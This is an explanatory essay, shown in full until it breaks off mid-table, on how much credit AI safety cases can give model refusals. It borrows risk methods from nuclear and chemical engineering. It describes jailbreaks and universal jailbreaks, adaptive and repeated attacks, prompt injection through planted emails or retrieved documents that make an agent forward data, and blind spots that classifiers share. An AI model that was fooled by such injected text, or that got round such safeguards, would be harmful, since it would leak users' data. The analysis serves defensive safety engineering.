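# How much credit a model's refusal deserves in a quantitative safety case

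## What it means to count a refusal as a barrier

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and cars for decades, and since 2024 researchers and developers have been applying the practice to the most capable AI models. Some of these safety cases estimate risk numerically, and it is hard to estimate how much a model's refusals reduce it. Suppose a developer pays people to try to get harmful help from a model, and the model refuses 90% of their requests. To use that result, the developer has to estimate how many fewer successful misuses there will be each year because the model refuses, and the 90% figure alone doesn't determine that number.

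OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the company's GPT-6 Astra model, reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (inputs written to get a model past its safeguards), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4%. It also says that other AI models wrote the prompts and that OpenAI tested the model alone, without the classifiers that accompany it in the product. The interval covers chance variation within one kind of prompt set, but not the possibility of a new attacker using a new method.

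In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that red teaming (authorised attempts to defeat a system's safeguards) can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this measurement to overall risk needed more research. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides the problem into choosing a measure of a safeguard and determining what value of that measure corresponds to a given level of risk.

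### From a safety case to a failure probability

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The paper quotes a Ministry of Defence definition that limits the claim of safety to a particular use in a particular setting, and the AI versions of the definition keep that limit in some form. A safety case therefore concerns a deployment, but a refusal rate describes only the model, which may run behind a classifier in one product and without one in another.

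Feakins and colleagues also argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash. They object that AI safety cases rely much more on what testers failed to find shortly before release. A refusal rate is this weaker kind of evidence, which is one reason to be careful with it.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers a top-level claim that a quantitative case can use: with its safeguards in place, an AI assistant does not pose more than a threshold amount of expected large-scale harm. A developer might state that threshold in deaths or in money per year. The paper compares the world with the assistant to the world without it, so only uplift counts, meaning the added risk of harm from making the system available.

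A barrier is anything that can stop a sequence of events from ending in harm. Its credit is the reduction in risk that a safety case assigns to it. Its failure probability, which engineers call the probability of failure on demand, is the chance that it does not stop a harmful attempt that reaches it. In an example from Engineers Ireland, a shutdown valve that fails to close one time in a hundred has a failure probability of 0.01. If the safety case grants full credit, a barrier with that failure probability cuts risk a hundredfold, and one with a failure probability of 0.1 cuts it tenfold.

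*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) examines a fuel tank that might overflow and explode, using layer of protection analysis, the process industry's standard shortcut for estimating such risks. Chambers, who works for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assigns the tank's high-level alarm a failure probability no lower than 0.1 because its gauge does not conform to the relevant safety standard. A second worker who checks the level gets credit only if that worker can stop the filling in time. So in the chemical industry, a barrier already has to meet conditions for credit beyond its score in a test.

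### Refusals, classifiers and fixed rules

Suppose an AI agent handles a company's email and files, and an outsider wants it to send out the customer database. Three quite different things might stop this.

The model itself may refuse a harmful request. Developers train this behaviour by showing the model many such requests and rewarding it for turning them down. The refusal comes from the same network that would have done the work, and nobody writes down the condition under which it happens.

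A classifier guard is a separate model that scores inputs or outputs and blocks those that score as harmful. In a hypothetical deployment described by Clymer and colleagues, one classifier checks every request and another checks the request and the answer together. OpenAI uses two tiers: a fast classifier picks out conversations on sensitive topics, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether to block the response. A block doesn't have to end the conversation. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 can either refuse a flagged prompt or pass it to a less capable model. Here, both refusals and classifier guards count as model-level safeguards because both are learned and both fail at some rate.

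The model's own refusals and the classifiers are separate barriers, and one can be missing while the other is in place. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested several configurations of a later OpenAI model. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with the classifiers switched off, rarely refused the requests in one biological-misuse test. Variants with the full production safeguards refused them throughout. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request on its own. Testing only the full product would not have revealed that the early model rarely refused without the classifiers.

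The third possibility is a deterministic control, which always acts the same way when its condition is met. In the example, it could be a permission check that lets the agent send files only to addresses on an approved list, no matter how persuasive the outsider's message was. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends that designs rely mainly on controls of this kind. In prompt injection, text inside a document or email works on a model as an instruction. Language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, so some risk of prompt injection will remain however well developers train them.

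Deterministic controls fail too. An administrator can put the wrong address on the list, a second tool can offer a route out that the check does not cover, or the rules can have gaps. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text of an agent's proposed actions. Across three collections of test cases, the rules missed 13.4% of the actions they should have blocked. On the one collection from a domain the rules did not target, they missed 52.9%, even with no attacker adapting to them.

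Deterministic controls and learned safeguards fail in different ways. A deterministic control misses the same things every time, and an engineer can usually trace a miss to a particular rule or setting, correct it, and expect it to stay corrected. Nobody can list the inputs that get past a learned safeguard, and retraining it against one of them doesn't guarantee that it will stop similar ones. Some deterministic controls are still incomplete. An attacker can word a message to get past a rule that looks for suspicious phrases, as Yang points out, whereas a check on the recipient's address covers every message that passes through it, whatever the wording.

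### The multiplication rule

The basic calculation is short:

frequency of harm = frequency of attempts × failure probability of barrier 1 × failure probability of barrier 2 × …

Chambers works through an example at a fuel site. Staff connect the wrong tank about once in 200 operations, so 50 operations a year produce 0.25 such errors a year. Three barriers, each with a failure probability of 0.1, reduce that by a factor of 1,000. Multiplying by the probabilities of ignition (0.8) and calm weather (0.03) gives 6 explosions per million years from this cause. Four other causes bring the total to about 22 per million years, roughly 200 times the target, so the site needs another barrier.

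Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts a year against an AI system with three barriers. For illustration, the model's refusal fails with probability 0.10 (as in the developer's test), a classifier guard with probability 0.05, and a deterministic control with probability 0.01.

| Barriers in place | Joint failure probability | Successful attempts per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 100 |
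| Refusal and classifier guard | 0.005 | 5 |
| Refusal, classifier guard and deterministic control | 0.00005 | 0.05 |

The joint failure probability is the chance that all the barriers in a set fail on the same attempt. The rate in the last row is one success every twenty years. A developer who gave the refusal no credit would have to report one every two years for the same system.

The product is right only if the failures are independent, meaning that an attempt that gets past one barrier is no more likely than any other to get past the next. This is a strong assumption, because the attempts that reach the classifier guard in this example have already got past the refusal, many of them because someone disguised them well. If the classifier guard misses half of those attempts instead of 5%, the joint failure probability rises tenfold to 0.0005. In the worst case, every attempt that defeats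 the deterministic control also defeats the other two barriers, and the joint failure probability is 0.01, or ten successes a year.

When several barriers fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The fuel tank, for example, can overflow because its level gauge sticks. The alarm takes its reading from the same gauge, so Chambers gives it no credit for this cause and sets its failure probability to 1. In its guidance, HSE tells designers to prevent such failures with diverse technology, independent utilities and physical separation. OpenAI attempts something similar when it trains biological refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards".

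Whether separate training makes barriers fail independently is an empirical question, and early results vary with the barriers paired. In Yang's tests, fixed rules and one AI judge together missed 1.3% of dangerous actions, close to the 1.4% predicted by multiplying their individual miss rates. Two AI judges together missed 5.2%, although multiplication predicted 1.1%. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for AI guardrails, calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact". *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, multiplies probabilities in the same way but warns that layers which all work on the meaning of a text may miss the same attack.

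### Failures at random and failures that someone looks for

Whether a valve at a fuel depot sticks doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so a long record of tests is a fair guide to whether it will work the next time it is needed. A failure probability of 0.10 means something different for a model's refusal, because an attacker will search for the cases where it fails.

A test that tries each prompt once could give a 90% refusal rate for two different reasons. Each request may have a fresh one-in-ten chance of getting through, so an attacker can succeed by repeating it. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% after ten tries and 90% after twenty-two. Or the model may always refuse nine phrasings out of ten and always comply with the tenth. Repeating a refused phrasing is then useless, but once an attacker finds the tenth, the barrier's failure probability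 is 1 for that attacker and for anyone they share the phrasing with.

An adaptive attacker, who changes method in response to the defences, will look for the second sort of weakness. The most useful to an attacker is a universal jailbreak, a single method that bypasses a model's safeguards on nearly all requests in a domain. OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any deep learning model, and aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources.

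A model's measured refusal rate can depend heavily on how much effort went into the prompts, as OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show. On a test set drawn from synthetic prompts, red teaming and real use, the model responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe biological requests. It refused only 10.3% of jailbreak prompts in the same category, which attacker models had written to get past GPT models. OpenAI had expected this low figure. A valve's failure rate also varies with conditions, but nobody chooses those conditions to defeat the valve. For multi-turn attacks, OpenAI reports a stricter score that counts a model as successful only if it withstands every attempt within the attacker's budget. This score is closer to what a safety case needs, though OpenAI still chose the attackers.

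Repeated attempts also undermine the three-barrier figure. Even if the barriers failed independently and each attempt were independent of the last, someone who automated 10,000 attempts, each with a 0.00005 chance of success, would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer noticed and closed the account. If the deterministic control were the only barrier, repeating a failed attempt unchanged would achieve nothing. Its 0.01 failure probability is better read as the share of attempts that happen to fall into a gap, and an attacker who learns where the gap is will aim for it.

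### Four ways to give credit

There are four views on how much of the 0.00005 a safety case may claim. The first gives the refusal little or no credit and rests the argument on deterministic controls; David C's advice leans this way. The second accepts the measured failure rate but corrects it because barriers tend to fail on the same attempts. The third, from Clymer and colleagues, credits the time that safeguards add to an attack and uses it to estimate how many people would give up. The fourth judges the safeguards as a whole and relies on monitoring and repair after release as backup. It starts from the observation in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) that some doubt remains in a typical safety case however good the evidence.

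They differ on three questions of fact. The first is whether the layers fail together. If they do, multiplying the three numbers gives the wrong result even when each number is right. The second is whether a rate measured in a test predicts what an adaptive attacker achieves, which affects whether the 0.10 and the 0.05 are right before anyone multiplies them. The third is whether the barrier is present on every path to the model and whether the developer repairs it in time. On a path where the refusal is missing, its failure probability is 1, whatever rate the test measured.

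## The case for giving refusals little or no credit

A nuclear plant's ordinary control systems keep the reactor within its normal limits, but operators usually claim no credit for them in the safety case. *Safety Related Systems and Instrumentation* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes this as the normal expectation. A developer could treat a model's refusal in the same way. It would still train the model to refuse and keep that behavior in the product, but it would set the probability that refusal fails to 1 in the calculation and show that the system is safe enough without it.

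Support for giving refusals little or no credit comes from safety engineers, who limit what an operator may claim for complex equipment that wasn't built as a safety device, and from security researchers, who design AI agents on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes fool the model. Most of them argue that the safety case shouldn't depend on such a layer, not that the layer does nothing.

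### How engineers count a layer

Layer of protection analysis, which Chambers applied to the fuel tank, examines one scenario at a time. Each scenario consists of an initiating event and the harm it could lead to. The following example uses invented numbers to apply the analysis to the company whose AI agent handles email.

1. Estimate how often the initiating event happens. Suppose outsiders send the agent 20 messages a year telling it to email out the customer database.
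2. Set a tolerable frequency for the harm. Suppose the company accepts one leak a century, or 0.01 a year.
3. List the barriers, strike out any that don't qualify as protection layers, and give each of the rest a failure probability. Suppose only the permission check qualifies, at 0.01.
4. Multiply. The result is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 leaks a year, or one every five years.
5. Compare this with the tolerable frequency. It is 20 times too high, so the company needs another layer with a failure probability of 0.05 or lower.

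In *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, Jahanian (2025) describes the purpose of the exercise as its last step, in which the gap between the estimated and the tolerable frequency sets the target for the next safety function. If the company gives the model's refusal a failure probability of 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.02 leaks a year, and the next layer needs to stop only half of what reaches it. Credit for the refusal therefore lets the company build weaker safeguards elsewhere, which is why engineers are strict about granting it.

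Jahanian points out that the multiplication requires layers that are independent of one another and of the initiating event. HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) warned that the method suits complex systems poorly, because significant dependence between failures violates this assumption. Where engineers can't ignore the dependence, Jahanian recommends a fault tree, which starts from the harm, works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it, and can include shared causes explicitly. An analyst who gives a dependent layer no credit is therefore following a rule of the simpler method, and a fuller analysis might find that the layer reduces the risk somewhat.

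### Ceilings on what an operator may claim

The closest thing in a chemical plant to a model's refusal is probably the basic process control system, which keeps temperatures, pressures and levels where the operators want them. It can prevent an accident, but its main job is to run the plant. The process industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, restricts when this system may count as a protection layer. According to Kenexis, a safety consultancy, the standard caps the system's risk reduction at a factor of 10, which means a failure probability no lower than 0.1. No more than two such items are allowed per scenario, they must meet independence requirements, and a spare controller on hot standby does not count as redundancy.

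A refusal likewise comes from the same network that does the model's ordinary work. If developers adopted the same ceiling, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests in a test would get the same tenfold credit as one that refused 90%. The ceiling would barely affect the 91.5% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, but it would matter much more to a developer claiming a hundredfold or thousandfold reduction.

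Nuclear regulators limit the reliability that operators can claim for software in particular. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) starts from a failure probability of about 0.3 and calls for a robust justification of anything lower. The justification must include evidence of high quality at every stage of production and a thorough examination of the finished system by people independent of its supplier. ONR considers 0.0001 the lowest failure probability an operator can justify for any single computer-based safety system with current techniques, however good the evidence.

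| System | Lowest failure probability an operator may normally claim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Software without a robust justification | about 0.3 | ONR |
| Ordinary process control system | 0.1 | Kenexis |
| Several low-integrity computer systems in one fault sequence, taken together | about 0.1 | ONR |
| Any single computer-based safety system | 0.0001 | ONR |

The limit on the combined credit for several systems would change an AI safety case the most. In the earlier example of 1,000 harmful attempts a year, the three barriers together let through 0.05 attempts a year. If the safety case may assume a combined failure probability no lower than 0.1 for the two learned safeguards, the figure rises to one a year. With no credit for either, it is ten a year.

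ONR bases its caution on how software fails. Mechanical parts mostly fail at random, so a second copy helps. Software fails when a particular input reaches a particular fault, and a second copy that receives the same input may fail with it. Different software might avoid this, but ONR says it "remains an open question" whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems are independent enough to multiply their failure probabilities. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, the reactor protection needed a combined failure probability of one in ten million. The operator reached it by multiplying 0.001 for the primary system by 0.0001 for the secondary system, an argument that relied on the secondary system being simple hardware.

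The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, a group of regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries, takes a similar position in *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026). It forbids an operator to present four systems that each fail one time in ten as equivalent to one that fails one time in ten thousand. It also recommends keeping the claims for complex control systems low and finding the necessary risk reduction elsewhere, for example in simple protection systems. This is very close to the case for leaving a refusal out of the calculation. The task force adds that its positions still apply when operators consider AI and machine learning for nuclear plants.

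Engineers developed these ceilings for systems such as reactor controls, mainly with accidental faults in mind, and did not derive them from measurements of language models. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields. The particular numbers may not transfer to chatbots, but the reasoning transfers better because a language model is harder to inspect than conventional software and its attackers look for the inputs on which it fails.

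### Putting a refusal through the tests

Primatech, another process safety consultancy, says a safeguard must at least be effective, independent and auditable to count in a layer of protection analysis. The same safeguard may qualify in one scenario and not in another. Whether a refusal qualifies depends on whether the scenario is misuse, where a customer asks a chat model for harmful help, or prompt injection, where an outsider tries to take control of the company's agent through an email.

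The layer must be **effective**, meaning that it can stop the scenario when needed. In the misuse scenario, a refusal can often do this, at least against plain requests, though OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that the refusal rate can fall a long way once someone works on the wording. In the injection scenario, the model may have nothing obviously harmful to refuse, because emailing files is part of the agent's job. It would have to notice that the instruction came from the wrong person, and a refusal rate measured on dangerous questions is poor evidence that it will.

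ONR warns against a similar use of averages. If a control system with 100 different actions fails once a year, an operator may not assume that each action fails once a century, because a single action might account for all the failures. Each fault sequence needs enough protection to cope if its own action is this "rogue". By the same logic, a 90% refusal rate across many topics can't support a claim about one of them, since the model might refuse almost nothing on that topic. ONR does allow averaging when an operator adds up the total accident frequency across faults with the same consequence and protection. Similarly, the average refusal rate could be useful in an estimate of total harm, provided that the topics are about equally dangerous and the test reflects what people attempt.

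The layer must be **independent** of the initiating event and of the other layers. In the injection scenario, the sequence begins when the model reads the outsider's text, and the refusal depends on the same model judging that text correctly. If the text fools the model into accepting the instruction, the model won't refuse, much as the fuel tank's alarm doesn't sound when the gauge sticks.

The misuse scenario is more favourable because it begins with a person's decision to seek harmful help, which is unrelated to any fault in the model. A refusal may also be fairly independent of a permission check, since a wrong address on the approved list has no obvious connection with how a message is worded. Independence from a classifier guard is harder to argue, because the guard reads the same conversation as the model.

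A layer must be **auditable**, meaning that someone can confirm it is there and works as claimed. Refusals are auditable in part, because a developer can rerun a set of prompts and keep the logs. But an inspector can't tell directly from the model what condition triggers a refusal, and each retrained version needs fresh evidence. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software similarly says that uncontrolled changes to a plant's software may invalidate its operating record. Failures are also hard to detect, because a model that wrongly complies produces an ordinary-looking answer, whereas a stuck valve can trip an alarm.

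On these tests, a refusal deserves no credit against prompt injection. It deserves some credit against misuse, but a cautious engineer would cap that credit at a low figure.

### What functional-safety guidance allows a learned component to do

Functional safety is the branch of engineering for equipment that must act correctly to keep people safe. Its main guidance on AI is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report classifies an AI component by its technology and by its use.

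Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II technology can't fully meet them, but engineers can identify extra requirements and tests to compensate. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently. Deep learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III, even though the software libraries they run on may be Class I.

The usage levels run from A, where the AI is part of the safety-related system while it operates, to D, where engineers have separated the AI so that it can't affect the safety function. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly. Examples are a component that changes how often the safety system has to act, and AI that clearly reduces risk further but whose failure would not push the risk above the acceptable level.

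A refusal that a developer keeps but doesn't count fits this description of level C. It reduces the number of harmful attempts that reach the permission check, and the system remains safe enough if the refusal fails. If the refusal is the only safeguard against serious harm, it serves as a level A safety function. The developer would then have to show that the model belongs in Class II, with requirements and tests adequate to the risk. The classes are qualitative and have no failure probabilities attached.

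The technical report does accept measured error rates as part of the justification for Class II and III technology. An engineer can test a model on a sample of inputs and calculate a confidence interval for its maximum error. This depends on the test inputs being sufficiently similar to those the system will receive in use, and an adaptive attacker has a strong incentive to choose inputs that differ from the tests. The report also says that a robust architecture, which can tolerate a failure safely, is preferable to improving only the quality of the AI. In one such architecture, a conventional supervisor surrounds the AI and lets it act only within safe limits.

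ISO and IEC are preparing a fuller successor, TS 22440. Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions around AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which gives application examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

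### Agents that stay within bounds when the model is fooled

Security researchers have reached a similar architecture from a different starting point, and like David C, they rely mainly on deterministic controls. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, its design should make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action.

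*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted emails and documents, but it has no access to tools and can only return information. A conventional interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against fixed policies before any tool acts.

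Suppose the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in a colleague's email, but an outsider has planted a different address there. Even if the second model returns the outsider's address, the interpreter still records that it came from untrusted text, and a policy can block the interpreter from sending a confidential file there. This protection doesn't depend on either model refusing, so a safety case for this scenario could set the refusal's failure probability to 1 and its main argument would still hold.

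CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that handle untrusted data, with its security guarantee in place. An undefended agent completed 84%. That seems a modest reduction in exchange for a guarantee, but the guarantee depends on the quality of the policies, which someone has to write. It also covers actions and data flows, not the truth of what the user reads, so an outsider's text could still distort a summary. The Bureau of Indian Standards document describes a related drawback of supervisors in general. If the limits are too simple, the AI ends up imitating the limiter, and there is little point in having the AI.

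### When the harm is in the text

An agent acts through tools, so a designer can add permission checks to them. A chat model can explain how to do something dangerous without using a tool or needing permission, and the harm is in the answer itself. A student and an attacker might send the same question word for word, and a fixed rule that blocks the subject would block both. Telling a bad request from a good one takes judgement about meaning and context. Developers use refusals and classifier guards for this because nobody knows how to write the rule.

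There are deterministic alternatives to refusals, such as restricting a model to verified users or not releasing it, but they don't act on the content of a request. Feakins and colleagues suggest acting earlier, by changing training so that a model is less capable in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters. Removing dangerous knowledge, if done thoroughly, would be a much stronger basis for a safety case than teaching a model not to share it, but it could also remove knowledge that doctors and researchers need.

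For a capable model on general release, giving both learned safeguards zero credit may leave the safety case with no barriers. The calculated risk would be the same as for a model that answered every question. The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested, which rarely refused on its own, would get the same score as its much stricter successor. Someone who holds the strict view can consistently accept this and conclude that the developer shouldn't release the model, but the developer can't use a safety case built on that view to judge whether a better safeguard has made the model any safer.

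Deterministic controls also miss what their designers did not foresee, as Yang's tests showed. Suppose a former contractor is still on the agent's list of approved addresses. The permission check will always pass a request to send that person the customer database. A model might still prevent the disclosure by refusing a request that makes no sense, though nobody should rely on that.

### Zero credit is also an estimate

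The contractor example shows what a zero-credit calculation assumes. For a system with a permission check and a refusal:

joint failure probability = P(check fails) × P(refusal fails, given that the check fails)

Full credit sets the second term to the refusal's measured failure rate, which is 0.10 in the running example. Zero credit sets it to 1, which assumes that the refusal never stops an attempt the permission check would miss. If the check misses 1% of 1,000 attempts a year, ten get past it. The safety case would then predict one successful attempt a year with full credit and ten with zero credit.

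A developer can test this claim, but would have to try the same attempts against each barrier separately, because an attempt that the model refuses never reaches the permission check. The developer would then look at the attempts that the check missed. If the model refused three out of ten of these, the second term would be about 0.7 and the expected number of successes about seven. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the term precisely, but even one genuine refusal would show that it was below 1 for that set of attempts.

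Setting the probability that a refusal fails to 1 is always safe as an upper limit, because no probability can exceed 1. As a best estimate, 1 is probably too high in most systems. Nuclear engineers use upper limits and best estimates for different purposes. ONR asks for conservative figures, at 95% to 99% confidence, when an operator justifies a particular safety system, while the plant-wide risk analysis typically uses best estimates. An AI safety case could likewise use 1 when arguing that an agent's permissions are strong enough, and a measured value when estimating total harm.

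A conservative figure causes problems when someone reads it as a best estimate. A developer who gives the refusal no credit could remove it without changing the calculated risk, and would see no reason to spend money improving it. ONR avoids this by requiring control systems to cope reliably with normal disturbances, whether or not the operator claims credit for those systems, because the number of demands on a safety system contributes directly to the number of accidents. A regulator could likewise leave refusals out of the risk calculation but still require developers to train and test them.

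## Crediting the measured failure rate, corrected for dependence

Engineers who estimate the total risk of a nuclear plant usually count every barrier they can put a number on, including ordinary control systems and human operators. They use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list the sequences of events that could end in harm, estimate the probability of each step, and add up the results. An analyst who applied this method to an AI system would give a model's refusal its measured failure rate and state how uncertain that rate is. The analyst would also estimate how often the refusal fails on attempts that get past the other barriers, which is probably between 0.10 (full credit) and 1 (zero credit).

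The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large assessment of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. It found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its support for the study's overall risk figure. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a series of small failures. The study's ranking of dangers was useful even though its overall risk figure was unreliable, and a developer could hope for roughly the same from a first assessment of an AI system.

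### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree runs forward from an initiating event and splits at each barrier. For the company whose AI agent handles email, the initiating event might be an outsider asking for the customer database. At the first split, the model either refuses (0.90) or complies (0.10). Only the requests it complies with reach the classifier guard, and only those the guard misses reach the permission check. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along the branch that ends in a leak. Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier splits, so the second number is the guard's miss rate on requests the model has already complied with.

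A fault tree works back from the leak to its causes and joins them with "and" and "or". The leak happens only if the refusal, the guard and the permission check all fail. The refusal may fail because of how someone worded the request, or because one route into the product uses a model without the safety training. If the same cause appears under two barriers, the analyst enters it as a single event, so that both barriers fail in the calculation when it occurs.

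Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an example of a shared cause. If a classifier that checks inputs can't read Telugu written in Latin letters, the classifier that checks outputs probably can't either. Suppose that 3% of attempts use a language that neither the refusal nor the guard can handle, and that both always fail on those. For their overall failure rates to stay at 0.10 and 0.05, they must fail on about 7.2% and 2.1% of the remaining attempts. Then:

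joint failure probability = 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.072 × 0.021 ≈ 0.031

That is six times the 0.005 that multiplication gives. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause, so the developer also learns what to fix.

Trees also reveal attacks that face fewer barriers than a diagram of the system suggests. In an illustrative calculation by Darapaneni and colleagues, 40% of direct prompt injections get past the model, 30% get past an input classifier, 50% get past an output filter, and 6% get past all three. When the injection is hidden in a retrieved document, the input classifier doesn't check it, and 42% get through. A request for a file the user isn't allowed to see passes all three layers every time, and only access control on the documents stops it. The percentages are assumptions, but they show how much the credit for the same layers can vary with the scenario.

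A tree covers only the sequences that someone thought of. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes an accident at the Large Hadron Collider in September 2008, when an electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The flow was substantially larger than in the worst credible incident of an earlier risk analysis. Physicists understand liquid helium far better than anyone understands a language model, so an AI developer should expect larger omissions.

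### Carrying the method over to AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use both kinds of tree. They work forward from what an AI system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and backward from harms to people, society and the environment. In one of their examples, which resembles the email agent, someone plants a misleading document in the collection that an AI system consults. The system retrieves it during a routine query, follows the instructions in it, and forwards sensitive data to an outsider.

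They see two main obstacles to using the traditional method unchanged. First, nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, the way an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates. Second, the network's behaviour changes with each round of fine-tuning and each new release, so past failures are a weaker guide than they are for grid equipment.

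Wisakanto and colleagues respond by having assessors place each likelihood in a broad band instead of giving a single figure. Assessors also record the evidence, the assumptions, and how far the result would move if an important assumption were wrong. When team members disagree, they compare their reasons and revise, leaning towards the highest reasonable estimate to avoid understating the risk. For steps that depend on one another, the framework allows a Bayesian network, a diagram that links events and gives the probability of each one conditional on the events that feed into it. The accompanying tool was a spreadsheet in early user testing at publication, so there is little evidence yet about how well its estimates match what happens.

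Broad bands make sense for refusals because sampling error is the smallest part of the uncertainty. OpenAI's confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra puts the refusal's failure probability between 0.056 and 0.116 on that set of prompts, a range of about a factor of two. Uncertainty about dependence between the refusal and the guard spans a factor of ten, as the formulas below show. If all three failure probabilities in the running example could be three times too high or too low, and the errors were all in the same direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27. The true rate, estimated at one successful attempt every twenty years, could then be anywhere from more than one a year to one every 540 years.

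### Formulas for dependence

The most direct correction adds a term for correlation:

joint failure probability = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure probabilities of the two barriers, and p₁p₂ is the probability that both fail if their failures are independent. The correlation between their failures, ρ, is zero if they are independent and positive if the barriers fail together more often than they would by chance. The square root, which depends on how much each barrier's results vary between success and failure, converts ρ into a probability.

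For the refusal (0.10) and the classifier guard (0.05), the square root is about 0.065. With ρ = 0.5, the joint failure probability is 0.005 + 0.033, or about 0.038. Even ρ = 0.1, usually considered a weak correlation, raises the joint failure probability from 0.005 to about 0.012. A developer who measured a correlation close to zero would therefore still have to check whether it was small enough to ignore.

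There is a limit to how bad dependence can get. Two barriers can't both fail more often than either one fails, so:

joint failure probability ≤ the smaller of p₁ and p₂

In the example, the joint failure probability cannot exceed 0.05, the guard's own failure probability. It reaches this limit at ρ ≈ 0.69, and putting ρ = 1 into the formula would give 0.070, which is impossible for these two barriers. At the limit the barriers are fully coupled, meaning that every attempt the guard misses also gets past the refusal. This has the same effect as giving the refusal, the weaker layer, no credit.

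Reliability engineers often use a simpler correction called the beta factor. Beta (β) is the share of a barrier's failures that come from a cause which defeats the other barriers as well. For two similar barriers that each fail with probability p:

joint failure probability ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures from a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. Adding more barriers of the same kind shrinks the second term but not the first. With p = 0.10 and β = 0.10, two barriers fail together with probability 0.018, three with 0.011 and four with 0.010. If the barriers were independent, four would fail together with probability 0.0001, a claim the nuclear regulators' task force forbids.

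When the barriers differ, an analyst can apply β to the smaller of their failure probabilities. With β = 0.10, the probability that a shared cause defeats both the refusal and the guard is 0.005, and the probability that both fail by coincidence is about 0.004, for a total of 0.009. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, includes a scoring scheme for choosing β, based on factors such as physical separation and diversity of design. Engineers developed that scheme for hardware, and nobody has an equivalent for a refusal and a classifier.

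The Reactor Safety Study used an even cruder method when analysts knew only that the dependence lay somewhere between none and total. It took the geometric mean of the joint failure probabilities at those two extremes, which in the example gives √(0.005 × 0.05), or about 0.016. This particular midpoint is hard to justify, but it is a better guess than independence when nobody has measured the dependence.

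### How engineers credit a fallible person

Nuclear engineers already give credit to people as a safety barrier, even though people have no specification, behave inconsistently and can be talked into mistakes. Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will get a task wrong. Analysts pay particular attention to cases where a second person checks the first person's work, because their errors may not be independent. The checker may trust a colleague, read the same misleading gauge, or be tired at the end of the same shift.

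Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1983) sets out five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula for the probability that a second person fails, given that the first has failed, where N is the second person's failure probability when working independently. The table applies these formulas to the running example, with the guard as the first barrier and the refusal (N = 0.10) as the second.

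| Dependence | Formula | Refusal fails, given that the guard misses | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 0.005 |
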